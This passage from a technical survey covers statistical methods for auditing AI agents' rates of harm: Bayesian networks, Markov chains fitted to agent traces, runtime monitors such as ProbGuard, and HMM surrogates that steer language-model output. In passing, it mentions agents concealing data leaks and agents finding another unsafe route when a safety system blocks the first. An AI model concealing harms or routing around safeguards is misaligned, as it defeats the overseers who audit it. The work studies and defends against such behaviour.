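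Solvers can also improve a network that a heuristic has already found. Vaidyanathan and Szeider (*Turbocharging Treewidth-Bounded Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, 2020) repeatedly pick up to ten variables from neighbouring groups in the tree decomposition and have a solver find the best parents for them. Extra conditions prevent the new arrows from forming a loop through the rest of the network or raising its width. They tested the method on about a hundred datasets with up to 4,000 variables. The heuristics had usually stopped well short of the best narrow network, since within an hour the method gained at least 10 BIC points on 95% of the networks at width 2, 79% at width 5 and 78% at width 8.

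Limiting a model's width can make queries much faster. Scanagatta and colleagues generated data from known networks with 1,000 or more variables and compared query times on the original and learned networks. Marginal queries on several of the originals had not finished after 30 minutes, while those on the k-MAX models always took less than 0.1 seconds, even at width 8. On smaller networks, finding the joint probability of five variables took about 60 seconds on average with the originals and under 5 seconds with the learned models. The team used an iterative method for all these queries, so the times are not those of a junction tree. They conclude that even recovering the original network perfectly would be of little use if that network were too slow to query.

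### Choosing the width limit

For yes-or-no variables, exact inference is usually practical at widths well above 10, so data and learning time tend to limit the width. A network of width k can have up to k parents per variable, and scoring every possible set of parents takes about N × n^(k+1) steps for N runs and n variables. *Learning Bounded Treewidth Bayesian Networks with Thousands of Variables* (Scanagatta, Corani and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the k-greedy paper, calls this infeasible for k above 3 or 4, so its software scores only the most promising sets. The paper also proves that, in the network with the best BIC score, the number of parents per variable grows at most as the logarithm of the number of runs, so small logs will not support large sets of parents even if the width limit allows them.

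A reasonable procedure is to set aside some runs, fit models of width 1, 2, 3 and so on to the others, and stop when the average log-likelihood of the held-out runs no longer improves. Like BIC, this average is barely affected by rare harms. In the 2018 experiments, widths 5 and 8 fitted held-out data better than width 2, but the average error in the probability of five randomly chosen facts hardly changed. That average error could also be small even if the probability of a rare leak were wrong by a factor of ten. The auditor should therefore check the fit separately on runs that contain the harm in question, if there are enough of them.

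### Filling in the rows

Estimating probabilities for rare combinations of parent values takes a lot of data. Suppose the model of the document-reading agent includes the arrow from U to H. To estimate the 90% concealment rate to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, the auditor needs roughly 35 leaks in runs with untrusted content. Such leaks occur in 0.2% of runs, so collecting them takes about 17,000 runs. At 4,000 runs, where adding the arrow begins to improve the BIC score, the auditor would have only about eight such leaks. If the agent concealed seven of them, Wilson's method would give an interval from 53% to 98%.

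An auditor who controls the inputs can reduce the number of runs by running the agent only with untrusted content. About 1,700 runs would then produce the 35 leaks. The tables conditioned on untrusted content remain valid, but the auditor must reset the probability of untrusted content to its share in the intended input distribution. Selecting runs by their outcome, for example by keeping only those with leaks, does not work because it distorts the leak rate.

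Some rows will contain no examples of a possible event. The agent leaks data in 0.1% of runs without a tool call. A sample of 1,000 runs would include about 780 runs without a tool call, and there is a 46% chance that none of those 780 contains a leak. Raw counting would then give such leaks zero probability in every query, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model would be infinite.

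The usual remedy is add-one smoothing, which pretends that each value has occurred once more than it has:

estimated probability = (count + 1) / (runs in the row + number of possible values).

With no leaks in 780 runs, add-one smoothing gives 1/782, or 0.13%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved that this method comes within ε of the best tables for a given graph, using a number of runs that grows as n × 2^(d+1)/ε for n yes-or-no variables with at most d parents each. Allowing one more parent per variable doubles the number of runs the guarantee requires.

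Smoothing can also overstate risk. The estimate of 0.13% happens to be close to the true 0.1%, but it would be the same if the true rate were one in a million. Concealment cannot happen without a leak, but smoothing gives it a positive probability in the rows without one. With one such row and 1,000 runs, this raises the estimated concealment rate about 0.1 percentage points above the true rate of 0.35%. A row with no runs gets a probability of 50%. If 2% of deployment runs fall into such rows in a harm table, smoothing adds one percentage point to the estimated harm rate.

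The auditor should therefore set the probability of impossible events to zero and smooth only the remaining entries. The auditor can then repeat each important query with a smaller added count. Adding 0.1 instead of 1 lowers the estimate for leaks without a tool call from 0.13% to 0.013%. An answer that changes this much depends more on the smoothing than on the logs, so the auditor should report an upper limit instead of a single figure.

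### Missing and hidden values

Sometimes the logs omit a variable that explains many others. In the earlier example where the type of task influences thirty behaviours, the full model has treewidth 1. If the logs omit the task type, all thirty behaviours depend on one another, and a tree can keep only 29 of the 435 links between them. *Learning a Tree-Structured Ising Model in Order to Make Predictions* (2016) notes that trees with hidden variables can represent every distribution that ordinary trees can, and more.

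The analyst can add the missing variable back as a hidden variable and fit the model by expectation-maximisation (EM). EM uses the current model to calculate the probability of each hidden value in each run, re-estimates the tables from those probabilities, and repeats. The analyst must choose how many values the hidden variable has, and different starting points can lead to different models.

A related method, structural EM, handles missing values in the records by alternating between filling them in and learning a new graph. Filling them in requires many queries, so a low-treewidth model speeds up the whole process. Scanagatta and colleagues combined structural EM with k-MAX at treewidth 6 and tested the combination on datasets with 1% to 15% of the values deleted. It restored the missing values about as accurately as a method based on random forests, in roughly a tenth of the time.

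To save memory, their version fills each gap with the most probable values instead of keeping a probability for each possibility. In an audit, this biases the estimated leak rate downward, because leaks are rare even when the agent calls the privileged tool, so a missing leak label will usually be filled in as "no leak". Standard EM avoids this by counting each missing label as a fraction of a leak. Their tests also deleted values at random, whereas an agent's logs may break off because something went wrong, such as a crash during a file transfer. In that case, the model should also include a variable for whether the log is complete.

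## Markov chains fitted to agent traces

A table with one row per run loses the order of events unless it has separate columns for every step. A Markov chain keeps the order and uses the same table of probabilities at every step. Several research teams have fitted such chains to the logs of AI agents and used them to calculate how likely a run is to end badly. Their work is the closest yet to an exact-inference audit, though most of it is meant for monitoring agents or predicting whether they will complete a task.

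### From a log to a probability

The method has four steps:

1. Assign each step of each run to one of a small number of states, such as "planning" or "acting".
2. Add an absorbing state for each outcome, such as success or an unsafe act. The chain never leaves an absorbing state.
3. Count how often each state follows each other state, and divide by the number of visits to the earlier one.
4. Solve a system of linear equations for the probability of ending in the unsafe state.

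The chain, unrolled in time, is a Bayesian network with one variable per step. Each variable has at most one parent, so the treewidth is 1, but each variable has as many values as there are states. With k states and T steps, exact inference takes about T × k² table entries, or 1.6 million for 40 states and 1,000 steps. The linear equations handle runs with no fixed length.

Suppose an invented agent alternates between planning and acting:

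| From | To plan | To act | To success | To unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Act | 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

Let Q be the 2 × 2 block of moves between the working states, and r the column of unsafe probabilities. The probability of t working moves followed by an unsafe act is Q^t × r. Adding this up over all t gives

(I + Q + Q² + …) × r = N × r, where N = (I − Q)^(-1).

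Each entry of N is the expected number of visits to one working state for a run that starts in another (or the same one). Here

N = (1/0.51) × [1, 0.98; 0.5, 1],

with a semicolon between the rows. A run that starts with planning therefore plans 1.96 times and acts 1.92 times on average, so

P(unsafe) = 1.96 × 0.02 + 1.92 × 0.03 = 0.097.

Risks of 2% and 3% per step accumulate to a risk of 9.7% per run. If the agent returned to planning after 80% of its actions instead of 50%, and succeeded correspondingly less often, the risk per run would rise to 23% even though the risks per step stayed the same.

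The chain can also show how step limits and design changes affect risk. Replacing N with (I − Q^d) × N counts only unsafe acts within d steps. With a limit of four steps, the risk is 7.4%. Halving the risk of acting would lower the risk per run to 6.8%, while halving the risk of planning would lower it only to 7.9%. These forecasts assume that the agent's other transition probabilities stay the same. They may change, since agents sometimes find another unsafe route when a safety system blocks the first.

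### What the chain adds to counting

Suppose an auditor fits this chain to 1,000 complete runs, which contain 1,961 planning steps and 1,922 actions. Of these runs, 39 end unsafely after a planning step and 58 after an action. The chain gives a 9.7% risk of an unsafe ending, but dividing the 97 unsafe runs by 1,000 gives the same figure.

The two figures always agree when the auditor fits the chain to complete runs without smoothing, because the expected visits under the fitted chain then equal the average visits in the log. This holds even if the agent's behaviour is nothing like a Markov chain, so agreement on the overall rate is not evidence that the chain is a good model.

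The chain is more useful for questions that are hard to answer well from the log alone, such as the risk from the agent's current state or the effect of a design change. Runs that ended early can also be used to fit the chain. All these answers depend on the Markov assumption.

Smoothing removes the exact agreement between the chain's probability and the observed rate, and with few runs the difference can be large. Suppose 30 runs contain 59 planning steps and 58 actions, and three runs end unsafely, one from planning and two from acting. The observed rate is 10%. Add-one smoothing of the five possible transitions raises the chain's probability of an unsafe ending to 15.3%, because the added risk at each step applies again every time the agent returns to that state.

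### A monitor that looks ahead

*ProbGuard* uses a fitted chain to warn of harm while an agent is running. An expert first writes a set of yes-or-no conditions, and each combination of answers is a state. For example, one rule for a household agent is that it must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. The conditions for this rule are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Without the third condition, a one-minute absence and a twenty-minute absence would be the same state.

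With n conditions there are up to 2^n states, although some combinations are impossible. The expert also rules out impossible transitions, such as a car reaching its destination after a collision. Add-one smoothing then applies only to the remaining transitions.

At each step, the monitor calculates the probability that the rest of the run will be safe and intervenes if it falls below a threshold. This calculation takes about 430 milliseconds. Because the chain stays fixed during use, the software can calculate the probability for every state in advance, which cuts the delay to under 50 milliseconds for 32 states.

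The household experiment used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and fitted each task's chain to 30 traces. When the monitor intervened, it either stopped the run or re-prompted the agent with a description of the risk.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
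| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Re-prompting cut the unsafe rate by about two-thirds and kept four-fifths of the completed tasks. Stopping at the same threshold was safer but prevented most of the useful work. Dantas and colleagues point out that the two-thirds reduction comes from a single study of household agents. They also say that runtime monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

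A monitor can work well with inaccurate probabilities as long as riskier states get lower safety scores, but an audit needs the probabilities to be right. False alarms in a second experiment give some reason to doubt the method's probabilities. That experiment applied the method to Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. On safe drives, the false alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The stricter thresholds did give earlier warnings. In one collision scenario, the warning came 12.6 seconds ahead at 0.3 and 38.7 seconds ahead at 0.7.

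If the probabilities were accurate, at least half of the drives flagged at a threshold of 0.5 would end in a violation. A false alarm rate of 75% would then require more than 43% of all drives in those scenarios to end in a violation. *ProbGuard* attributes the false alarms mainly to strict thresholds and partly to estimation error in the chain.

### How many runs a guarantee needs

*ProbGuard*'s rule for when to stop collecting traces gives a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned chain's answer is within ε of the true chain's. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 traces each. The experiments deliberately used 30 to test whether the monitor would be useful with a realistic amount of data.

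The requirement varies so widely because it depends on the conditioning number, B, which limits how much an error in the transition probabilities can grow by the time it reaches the final answer. The number of visits needed to each state grows roughly as (B/ε)². For the household tasks, B was between 1 and 481. A household agent usually moves forward through its task, for instance by picking up an object, opening a cupboard and putting the object inside, so an error has few chances to build up.

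In the driving data, by contrast, the probability of a car staying in the same state from one step to the next was over 99.9%, and the probabilities of moving to another state were below 1 in 100,000. If a car has a 1 in 100,000 chance per step of a violation and the same chance of finishing safely, it will commit a violation on half of its drives. If the chance of a violation is really 2 in 100,000, it will commit one on two-thirds of them. An error of 0.00001 in one transition probability therefore changes the probability of a violation on a drive by 0.17, about 17,000 times as much. In the driving chains, B reached 10^7 to 10^8, so the squared factor alone is at least 10^14.

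For driving, *ProbGuard* therefore drops the smoothing and treats transitions that never occurred in the log as impossible. It also gives a guarantee about only one property instead of all the properties an auditor might ask about. These changes lower the requirement to between 185 and 1,016 traces. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, estimating the unsafe rate by simple counting also takes 185 runs, so the chain saves no runs for that one probability.

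Even 100,000 traces would only guarantee an error of at most ten percentage points. If the true unsafe rate were 1%, the chain's estimate could be anywhere from 0% to 11%. Reducing ε to one percentage point would require about a hundred times as many traces.

*ProbGuard* also says that the guarantee does not cover errors caused by a poor choice of states, such as leaving out the time spent away from the kitchen.

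### Testing whether the chain needs a longer memory

An auditor can test part of the Markov assumption on the log. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) introduces TraceToChain, software that fits a chain with absorbing states for success and failure and then tests how well it matches the traces. The software describes each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step was a retry, and any error code, then uses a clustering algorithm to group similar steps into states. It chooses the number of groups using a score that is higher when steps are close to their own group and far from the nearest other group.

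Its first test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the distribution of the number of steps before success implied by the fitted chain with the one in the successful runs. It measures the largest gap between the two distributions and rejects the chain if a gap that large would be unlikely by chance.

The second test compares the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states. It uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which, like BIC, subtracts a penalty for complexity:

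ΔAIC = 2 × (extra parameters) − 2 × (gain in log-likelihood).

The first-order chain passes if ΔAIC is positive. With five working states and two outcomes, each row of the transition table has six free probabilities. The first-order chain has 5 rows and 30 parameters, while the second-order chain has 25 rows and 150 parameters. The second-order chain therefore has a lower AIC only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than 120.

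TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both the timing test and the AIC test. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* checked these tests on simulated logs. The combined procedure accepted all 30 logs from a first-order chain. On 15 logs from a second-order chain, the timing test rejected none, but the AIC test rejected all of them.

The timing test can miss memory. For example, suppose every working state has a 10% chance of leading to success at the next step and a 2% chance of leading to failure. The number of steps before success then has the same distribution regardless of how the agent moves between working states or how much those moves depend on the past. The test also uses only successful runs, so an auditor should repeat it for runs that end in harm.

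The AIC test can miss memory in an agent's behaviour. In the five-state example, 30 runs of ten steps would contain about 300 transitions. The second-order chain would have to improve the fit by 0.4 nats per transition to have the lower AIC, so the test would detect only very strong memory. The test also checks only one step further back. If an agent's behaviour depends on a password it read twenty steps earlier, its last two states may contain little information about it.

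TraceToChain also predicted held-out runs well. For each of seven agent frameworks, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* simulated 400 runs, fitted a chain to half of them and compared it with the other half. The predicted probability of success within any number of steps up to 50 was off by at most 5.3 percentage points. That error may be acceptable for a success rate, but it would be too large to estimate a 1% risk of harm.

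The simulated runs came from absorbing chains with some noise in the features, so the result shows that the software can recover a chain when one exists, but real agents may not behave like one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves raw traces from SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, for future work. It says both sets of traces still need stable definitions of the features of each step.

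### Learning the states from the log

Clustering is one way to avoid choosing the states by hand. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree instead. It builds on AgentGuard, which needs hand-written rules to turn logs into states. TriCEGAR records variables such as the number of files written and whether the tests have passed, then repeatedly picks the yes-or-no question about these variables that best predicts which tool the agent will use next. Each leaf of the tree is a state, so two situations that lead to the same tool can share a state even if one is much more dangerous.

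TriCEGAR fits a Markov decision process, which has separate transition probabilities for each tool but no fixed probabilities for choosing between tools. Its answers are therefore upper or lower bounds over every possible way of choosing tools. The prototype calculates only the best case, which is the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure. An auditor would also want the highest probability of failure, which the same kind of calculation can provide. The prototype uses no smoothing, so any harm absent from the log has probability zero.

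Koohestani and colleagues tried the prototype on 1,000 randomly generated sequences of file operations and another 1,000 with deliberate anomalies. It detected runs of abnormal length and runs with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it also raised many false alarms about the balance. They suspect some states were too broad. They plan to look for predicted paths to failure that no logged run supports and split the states responsible, but had not yet built this part.

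*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) allows several states to share a label. A language model labels each step with the type of action and the type of result. The Alergia algorithm then arranges the runs in a tree by their shared beginnings and merges two points if what follows them is statistically similar. Steps with the same label stay separate if what follows them differs, so the chain's states can encode some history that the labels omit.

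They applied this to an agent that breaks into deliberately vulnerable computers, using 20 runs on each of 12 machines. On one machine, the agent could discover that it had permission to run any command as the administrator. According to the learned chain, it used this permission immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. That detail would be hard to spot in the raw logs. The figure is rough, though, because even if all 20 runs passed through this state, the 95% interval would extend from about 15% to 52%. Small logs also make it harder to tell whether two states lead to different behaviour, so the algorithm may merge states that it should keep separate.

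### What real traces show

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) tests simple chains on twelve public datasets of agent logs, the largest such test so far. It uses the agent's most recent action as the state, which gives between 7 and 43 states per dataset. Knowing the previous action reduced the uncertainty about the next one by 51% to 68%. The remaining uncertainty could come from true randomness or from the effect of earlier events, and these percentages cannot distinguish the two.

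Features based on the chain's states also separated failed runs from successful ones. The best score was 0.94, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Failure here usually means the agent did not complete its task, which is far more common than serious harm.

One part of their method would be dangerous in an audit. To simplify the chain, they delete any transition that occurs exactly once in the log, unless it is the only way out of its state. This could remove the only recorded example of a harmful act. They also calculate how many runs it takes to see every transition at least once. If there are m possible transitions and each appears in at least a share p of runs, then

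ln(m/δ) / p

runs are enough with probability 1 − δ. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, p = 1% and δ = 5%, this comes to 693 runs. A transition that appears in one run in 10,000 would raise it to about 69,000, just to see that transition once.

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) provide indirect evidence about how much the order of events matters. They collected 50 runs per task from each of three models on three benchmarks, grouped similar steps into states, and trained classifiers to predict success. One classifier received only the number of visits to each state, while others also received sequences of two or five states. On customer service tasks, the visit counts alone scored 0.860, 0.917 and 0.919 for the three models, and with pairs of states added, the scores were 0.868, 0.917 and 0.917. Order clearly helped in only one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark,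 where pairs raised the score from 0.913 to 0.948.

This is mildly encouraging, since a chain also calculates the probability of each outcome from expected visits. But the classifiers received complete runs and predicted only their outcomes, which does not test whether the agent's next step depends on more than its current state.

In real traces, how often agents make each transition depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, so a fitted chain applies narrowly. Cho and colleagues built a single automaton from the customer service runs of four language models, and it could replay the runs of all four. But replaying a run only requires each transition to be possible, so this result doesn't show that the models made the transitions equally often.

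*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) measures such differences in 143,209 coding runs. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with a built-in editing tool in one scaffold and 92% in another. The paper also compares 60 pairs of configurations that shared a scaffold and had nearly equal success rates. Every pair differed measurably on at least two of six measures of how the agents worked, such as the number of actions or how often they ran tests.

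Raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from the lowest to the highest setting tested increased its average number of actions per run from 31 to 54. If each action carried a 0.1% risk of harm, the risk per run would rise from about 3% to 5%. An auditor should therefore fit a new chain whenever the model, scaffold or effort setting changes.

Pooling different tasks can also confound failure with task difficulty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that failed coding runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones for every agent it studied. But harder tasks produced longer runs whatever the outcome, so part of the difference may come from the tasks.

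Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. At each step of an easy task, the agent has a 20% chance of finishing and no chance of harm. At each step of a hard task, it has a 4% chance of finishing safely and a 1% chance of harm. Overall, 10% of runs end in harm, and a single chain fitted to all the runs gives the same figure. But the chain also gives a constant 0.8% risk of harm per step, while the true risk rises from 0.5% at the first step to 0.97% after twenty steps, because by then nearly all the remaining runs are on hard tasks.

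The pooled chain also overestimates the chance of harm over repeated attempts. If the agent tries one randomly chosen task ten times, treating the attempts as independent gives a 65% chance of at least one harmful run. The true figure is 45%, because half of the tasks are harmless however often the agent tries them. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that hidden differences of this kind always make the true probability lower than the one calculated by assuming independence. Fitting separate chains to easy and hard tasks would correct both errors, but there would be fewer runs to fit each chain.

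Finally, the labels may be wrong. Badertdinov and Golubev sort actions into ten categories with fixed rules. On a sample of 500 actions, the rules agreed with the consensus of six language models 82.4% of the time. For rare harms, even much smaller error rates matter. If 0.1% of steps are unsafe, and a labeller catches all of them but also marks 0.1% of the harmless steps as unsafe, the estimated risk per step is about twice the true risk.

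Wrong labels can also make a Markov chain look as if it has a longer memory. Suppose an agent's true states form a Markov chain, but the log sometimes records "acting" as "planning". The previous label then helps show whether the current one is correct, so it improves the prediction of the next step even though the next true state depends only on the current one. A second-order chain may fit such a log better than a first-order chain, but a hidden Markov model with the labels as its outputs describes it more directly.

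## Hidden Markov models trained to imitate language models

A hidden Markov model (HMM) can describe mislabelled agent logs, and it can also describe a language model's text, with each step producing one token. Since 2023, researchers have trained HMMs on text written by language models and used them to control what those models write next, by calculating exact probabilities for events in future text, such as the appearance of a certain phrase. An auditor could use the same HMM to calculate how often the phrase appears.

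### A sum that is too long for the language model

Multiplying a language model's next-token probabilities gives the probability of any one complete text. But to find the probability that a reply will contain a certain phrase, we have to add up the probabilities of all the replies that contain it. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^94 possible passages of 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the universe (Van den Broeck, 2025, *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models*). For language models of this kind, even approximating such sums is often provably hard (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025, *TRACE Back from the Future*).

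An HMM can calculate the sum because its only memory is a hidden state with h possible values. It uses three tables, which give the probabilities of the first state, of each next state z′ given the current state z, and of each token x given the state that produces it.

In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) filled in these tables by sampling text from the language model and maximising the average log probability that the HMM gives to the samples. This also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the language model to the HMM, because the language model's own average log probability does not depend on the HMM. The text does not show the hidden states, so they used expectation-maximisation. They trained an HMM with 4,096 states for 40 rounds, each on 200,000 new samples of 32 tokens. An auditor who can run the language model can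 keep generating training text, so estimation error is less of a problem than with a fixed set of agent logs, but structural error remains.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Two recursions answer the queries. The forward recursion summarises the text so far. Let F_t(z) be the joint probability of the first t tokens and of being in state z at step t. Then

F_t(z) = p(x_t | z) × Σ F_{t−1}(z′) × p(z | z′), summed over all z′.

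Dividing F_t(z) by its total over all states gives the probability of each hidden state, given the text.

The backward recursion covers the future. Suppose some tokens are marked as harmful, and let B_t(z) be the probability that none of them appears after step t if the state at step t is z. In a text of n tokens, B_n(z) = 1, and

B_t(z) = Σ p(z′ | z) × p(unmarked token | z′) × B_{t+1}(z′), summed over all z′.

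Weighting B_t(z) by the probability of each present state gives the answer for a particular text.

Take an HMM with two states, calm and risky. It produces the first token in the calm state. From calm it moves to risky with probability 0.01, and from risky it stays risky with probability 0.9. A marked token appears with probability 0.2 in the risky state and never in the calm one. For three tokens, the recursion starts at the end:

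| No marked token after | If calm | If risky |
|---|---|---|
| Token 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.998 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 |
| Token 1 | 0.99 × 0.998 + 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.9946 | not needed |

The chance of at least one marked token is therefore 1 − 0.9946 = 0.0054. Over 100 tokens it rises to about 50%.

The forward recursion updates the risk as the text appears. If the second token is marked, the state is certainly risky, and the third token is marked with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. If the second token is unmarked, F_2 is 0.99 for calm and 0.008 for risky. The probability of the risky state is then 0.008 / 0.998 = 0.8%, and the third token is marked with probability 0.34%.

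Each step uses every pair of the h hidden states, so n tokens take about n × h² operations. This is the earlier formula for the number of operations at treewidth 1, with h values per variable. With 4,096 states, a step takes about 17 million operations, and with 32,768 it takes about a billion. The backward table does not depend on the text so far, so the software can compute it once and reuse it for every prompt.

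### Multiplying the model by a rule

Handling a phrase of several tokens also requires tracking how much of it has been read, which a deterministic finite automaton can do. An automaton reads a text one token at a time, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts the text if it finishes in an accepting state. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, give the example of requiring the phrase "gets cold" to appear. The automaton for this rule has three states: nothing relevant yet, "gets" just read, and phrase found. Once it reaches the last state, it stays there.

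The backward recursion then runs over pairs, each made up of a hidden state z and an automaton state s:

B_t(z, s) = Σ p(z′ | z) × p(x | z′) × B_{t+1}(z′, s′), summed over all z′ and x,

where s′ is the state to which token x moves the automaton from s. At the end of the text, B_n(z, s) is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Many tokens cause the same move, so the software can add up their probabilities in advance. For an automaton with m links between its states, the calculation takes time proportional to n × m × h².

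The pairs act as the hidden states of a larger HMM. A new rule requires a new automaton but no further training. In the calm-and-risky example, an auditor might ask for the probability of two marked tokens in a row. In a text of three tokens, this can happen only at the second and third, with probability 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.00036.

This number is right only if the automaton is deterministic. In a nondeterministic automaton, one token can allow several moves, so a text may have several accepting paths. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that treating such an automaton as an HMM weights each text by its number of accepting paths, so a harmful text with three paths would count three times.

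Making the automaton deterministic can make it exponentially larger. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, consider the rule that the kth token from the end must be one of a set of keywords. A nondeterministic automaton needs about k states for this, and a deterministic one about 2^k. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that both kinds describe only regular languages, which exclude most programming languages. If the text has a maximum length, an automaton exists for any rule about its tokens, but it may be too large to use.

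### From keywords to toxicity

The systems built on these calculations all steer text in the same way. For each candidate next token, they multiply two numbers:

P(next token | text, rule) ∝ P_LM(next token | text) × P_HMM(rule satisfied | text, next token).

This would be Bayes' rule if both factors came from the same model. Van den Broeck calls the substitution "abusing Bayes rule". In his example, a language model gives "in" probability 0.3 and "to" probability 0.1 after "It's a pain". The chance that the finished text will be non-toxic is 0.1 after "in" and 0.8 after "to". The products are 0.03 and 0.08, so "to" becomes more likely than "in".

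GeLaTo, the 2023 system by Zhang and colleagues, steered GPT2-large to write sentences containing three to five given concepts, and every sentence contained the concepts required. It scored 29.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with sentences written by people, while the best earlier method without task-specific training scored 28.6. The scores rose during training as the HMM fitted the language model better. GeLaTo handled only keyword rules, and its computation doubled with each additional concept.

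Ctrl-G, from 2024, accepts any rule written as a deterministic automaton. Zhang and colleagues trained an HMM with 32,768 states on five million samples to imitate the language model TULU2-7B. They then tested Ctrl-G on inserting passages into stories, in most cases with required phrases, a length limit or both. Its passages met the rules and were rated above 3 out of 5 for quality in 79% of cases, compared with 24% for GPT-4. For continuing a story, the figures were 92% and 56%, although people rated GPT-4's writing slightly higher. Newer models still struggle with awkward rules. In Sun and Meel's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna satisfied 61% of 500 constraints with prompting alone.

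TRACE (2025) extends the method to attributes such as toxicity, which can't be precisely defined in terms of words. Weng and colleagues give each token x a weight w(x) between 0 and 1 and estimate the probability that a text is non-toxic by multiplying its tokens' weights. In the backward recursion, the sum of p(x | z′) × w(x) over all tokens replaces the probability of an unmarked token. If marked tokens have weight 0 and all others have weight 1, this is the same calculation as in the calm-and-risky example.

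Their HMM for GPT2-large had 4,096 states. For each of 10,000 prompts, they sampled 25 continuations and scored them with Perspective, an automated toxicity rater. Without steering, 25.4% of prompts produced at least one toxic continuation. TRACE reduced this to 2.6%, or 1.6% at a stronger setting. It added about 10% to the time needed to generate text. Perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model, a rough measure of how unnatural the text is, rose from 25.6 to 27.5, or 29.8 at the stronger setting. On Gemma-2B, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 23% to 2%. An HMM trained on a tenth as many samples still reduced it to 3%.

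### A surrogate that barely notices the context

These results are compatible with a surrogate that makes poor use of the preceding text. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* demonstrates this with the opening "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" should make "season" and "game" much less likely as the next word, but it hardly changed the standard HMM's predictions.

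The paper's remedy, called LTLA, uses the language model to read the text so far and the HMM to look ahead. The language model has already turned the text into a list of internal values. A small added layer converts these into probabilities for the HMM's hidden states, replacing the forward recursion:

Q(future | text) = Σ r(z | text) × Q(future | z), summed over all z,

where Q is the surrogate's probability and r is the output of the added layer. One set of HMM tables serves every text, so the backward calculation is still exact and reusable. The context can still affect the forecast only through the probabilities of the hidden states, however detailed the language model's internal values are.

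LTLA reduced perplexity by roughly 10–15% at every number of hidden states tested, and by 60% for the first token after the context. With the GPT2-large model trained on keyword sentences, it raised BLEU from 29.0 to 32.1. LTLA also works with images, which an ordinary HMM over tokens cannot take as input. An LTLA surrogate with 152,100 hidden states cut toxicity by about a quarter in captions written by Qwen2-VL-2B.

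On the GPT2-large toxicity test, however, the much better forecasts made almost no difference. With the standard HMM, 1.6% of prompts had a toxic continuation, compared with 1.5% with LTLA. Little toxicity was left to remove, but the result also suggests that steering can work well with a surrogate whose probabilities are quite inaccurate.

Unlike with a standard HMM, an auditor using LTLA cannot sum over all possible prompts in one calculation, because the added layer needs the language model's internal values for each prompt. The auditor would have to estimate the overall rate by averaging the surrogate's exact answers over a sample of prompts, which introduces sampling error.

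### Why steering tolerates errors that an audit cannot

In steering, the surrogate only adjusts the choice of next token. The language model still supplies the candidate tokens and their probabilities, which it recomputes from the actual text at each step. In a measurement, the surrogate supplies the probabilities for the entire continuation.

An error that multiplies the surrogate's probabilities for all candidates by the same factor does not affect steering. In the "It's a pain" example, suppose the surrogate's probabilities of a non-toxic ending were 0.01 and 0.08 instead of 0.1 and 0.8. The products would be ten times smaller, but between these two candidates the steered model would still choose "to" 73% of the time. An auditor who reported the surrogate's probabilities, however, would be wrong by a factor of ten.

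The contrast is sharper for rare harms. In the calm-and-risky example, if training gave a probability of 0.001 for moving from calm to risky when the true value is 0.01, the estimated chance of a marked token in three steps would fall from 0.0054 to 0.00054. A system steering away from marked tokens uses the chance of avoiding them, which would rise only from 0.9946 to 0.9995. That half-percent difference is too small to have much effect on the text.

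A perfect record of following rules isn't evidence of accurate probabilities either. The automaton guarantees compliance by ruling out any token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy. Sun and Meel also tested XGrammar, which blocks invalid tokens without using an HMM, and it too satisfied all 500 constraints. Its text was worse, and in one case it repeated the word "end" 46 times before satisfying the rule. The HMM helps the required words appear naturally, and HMMs with just 128 hidden states clearly improved the quality ratings.

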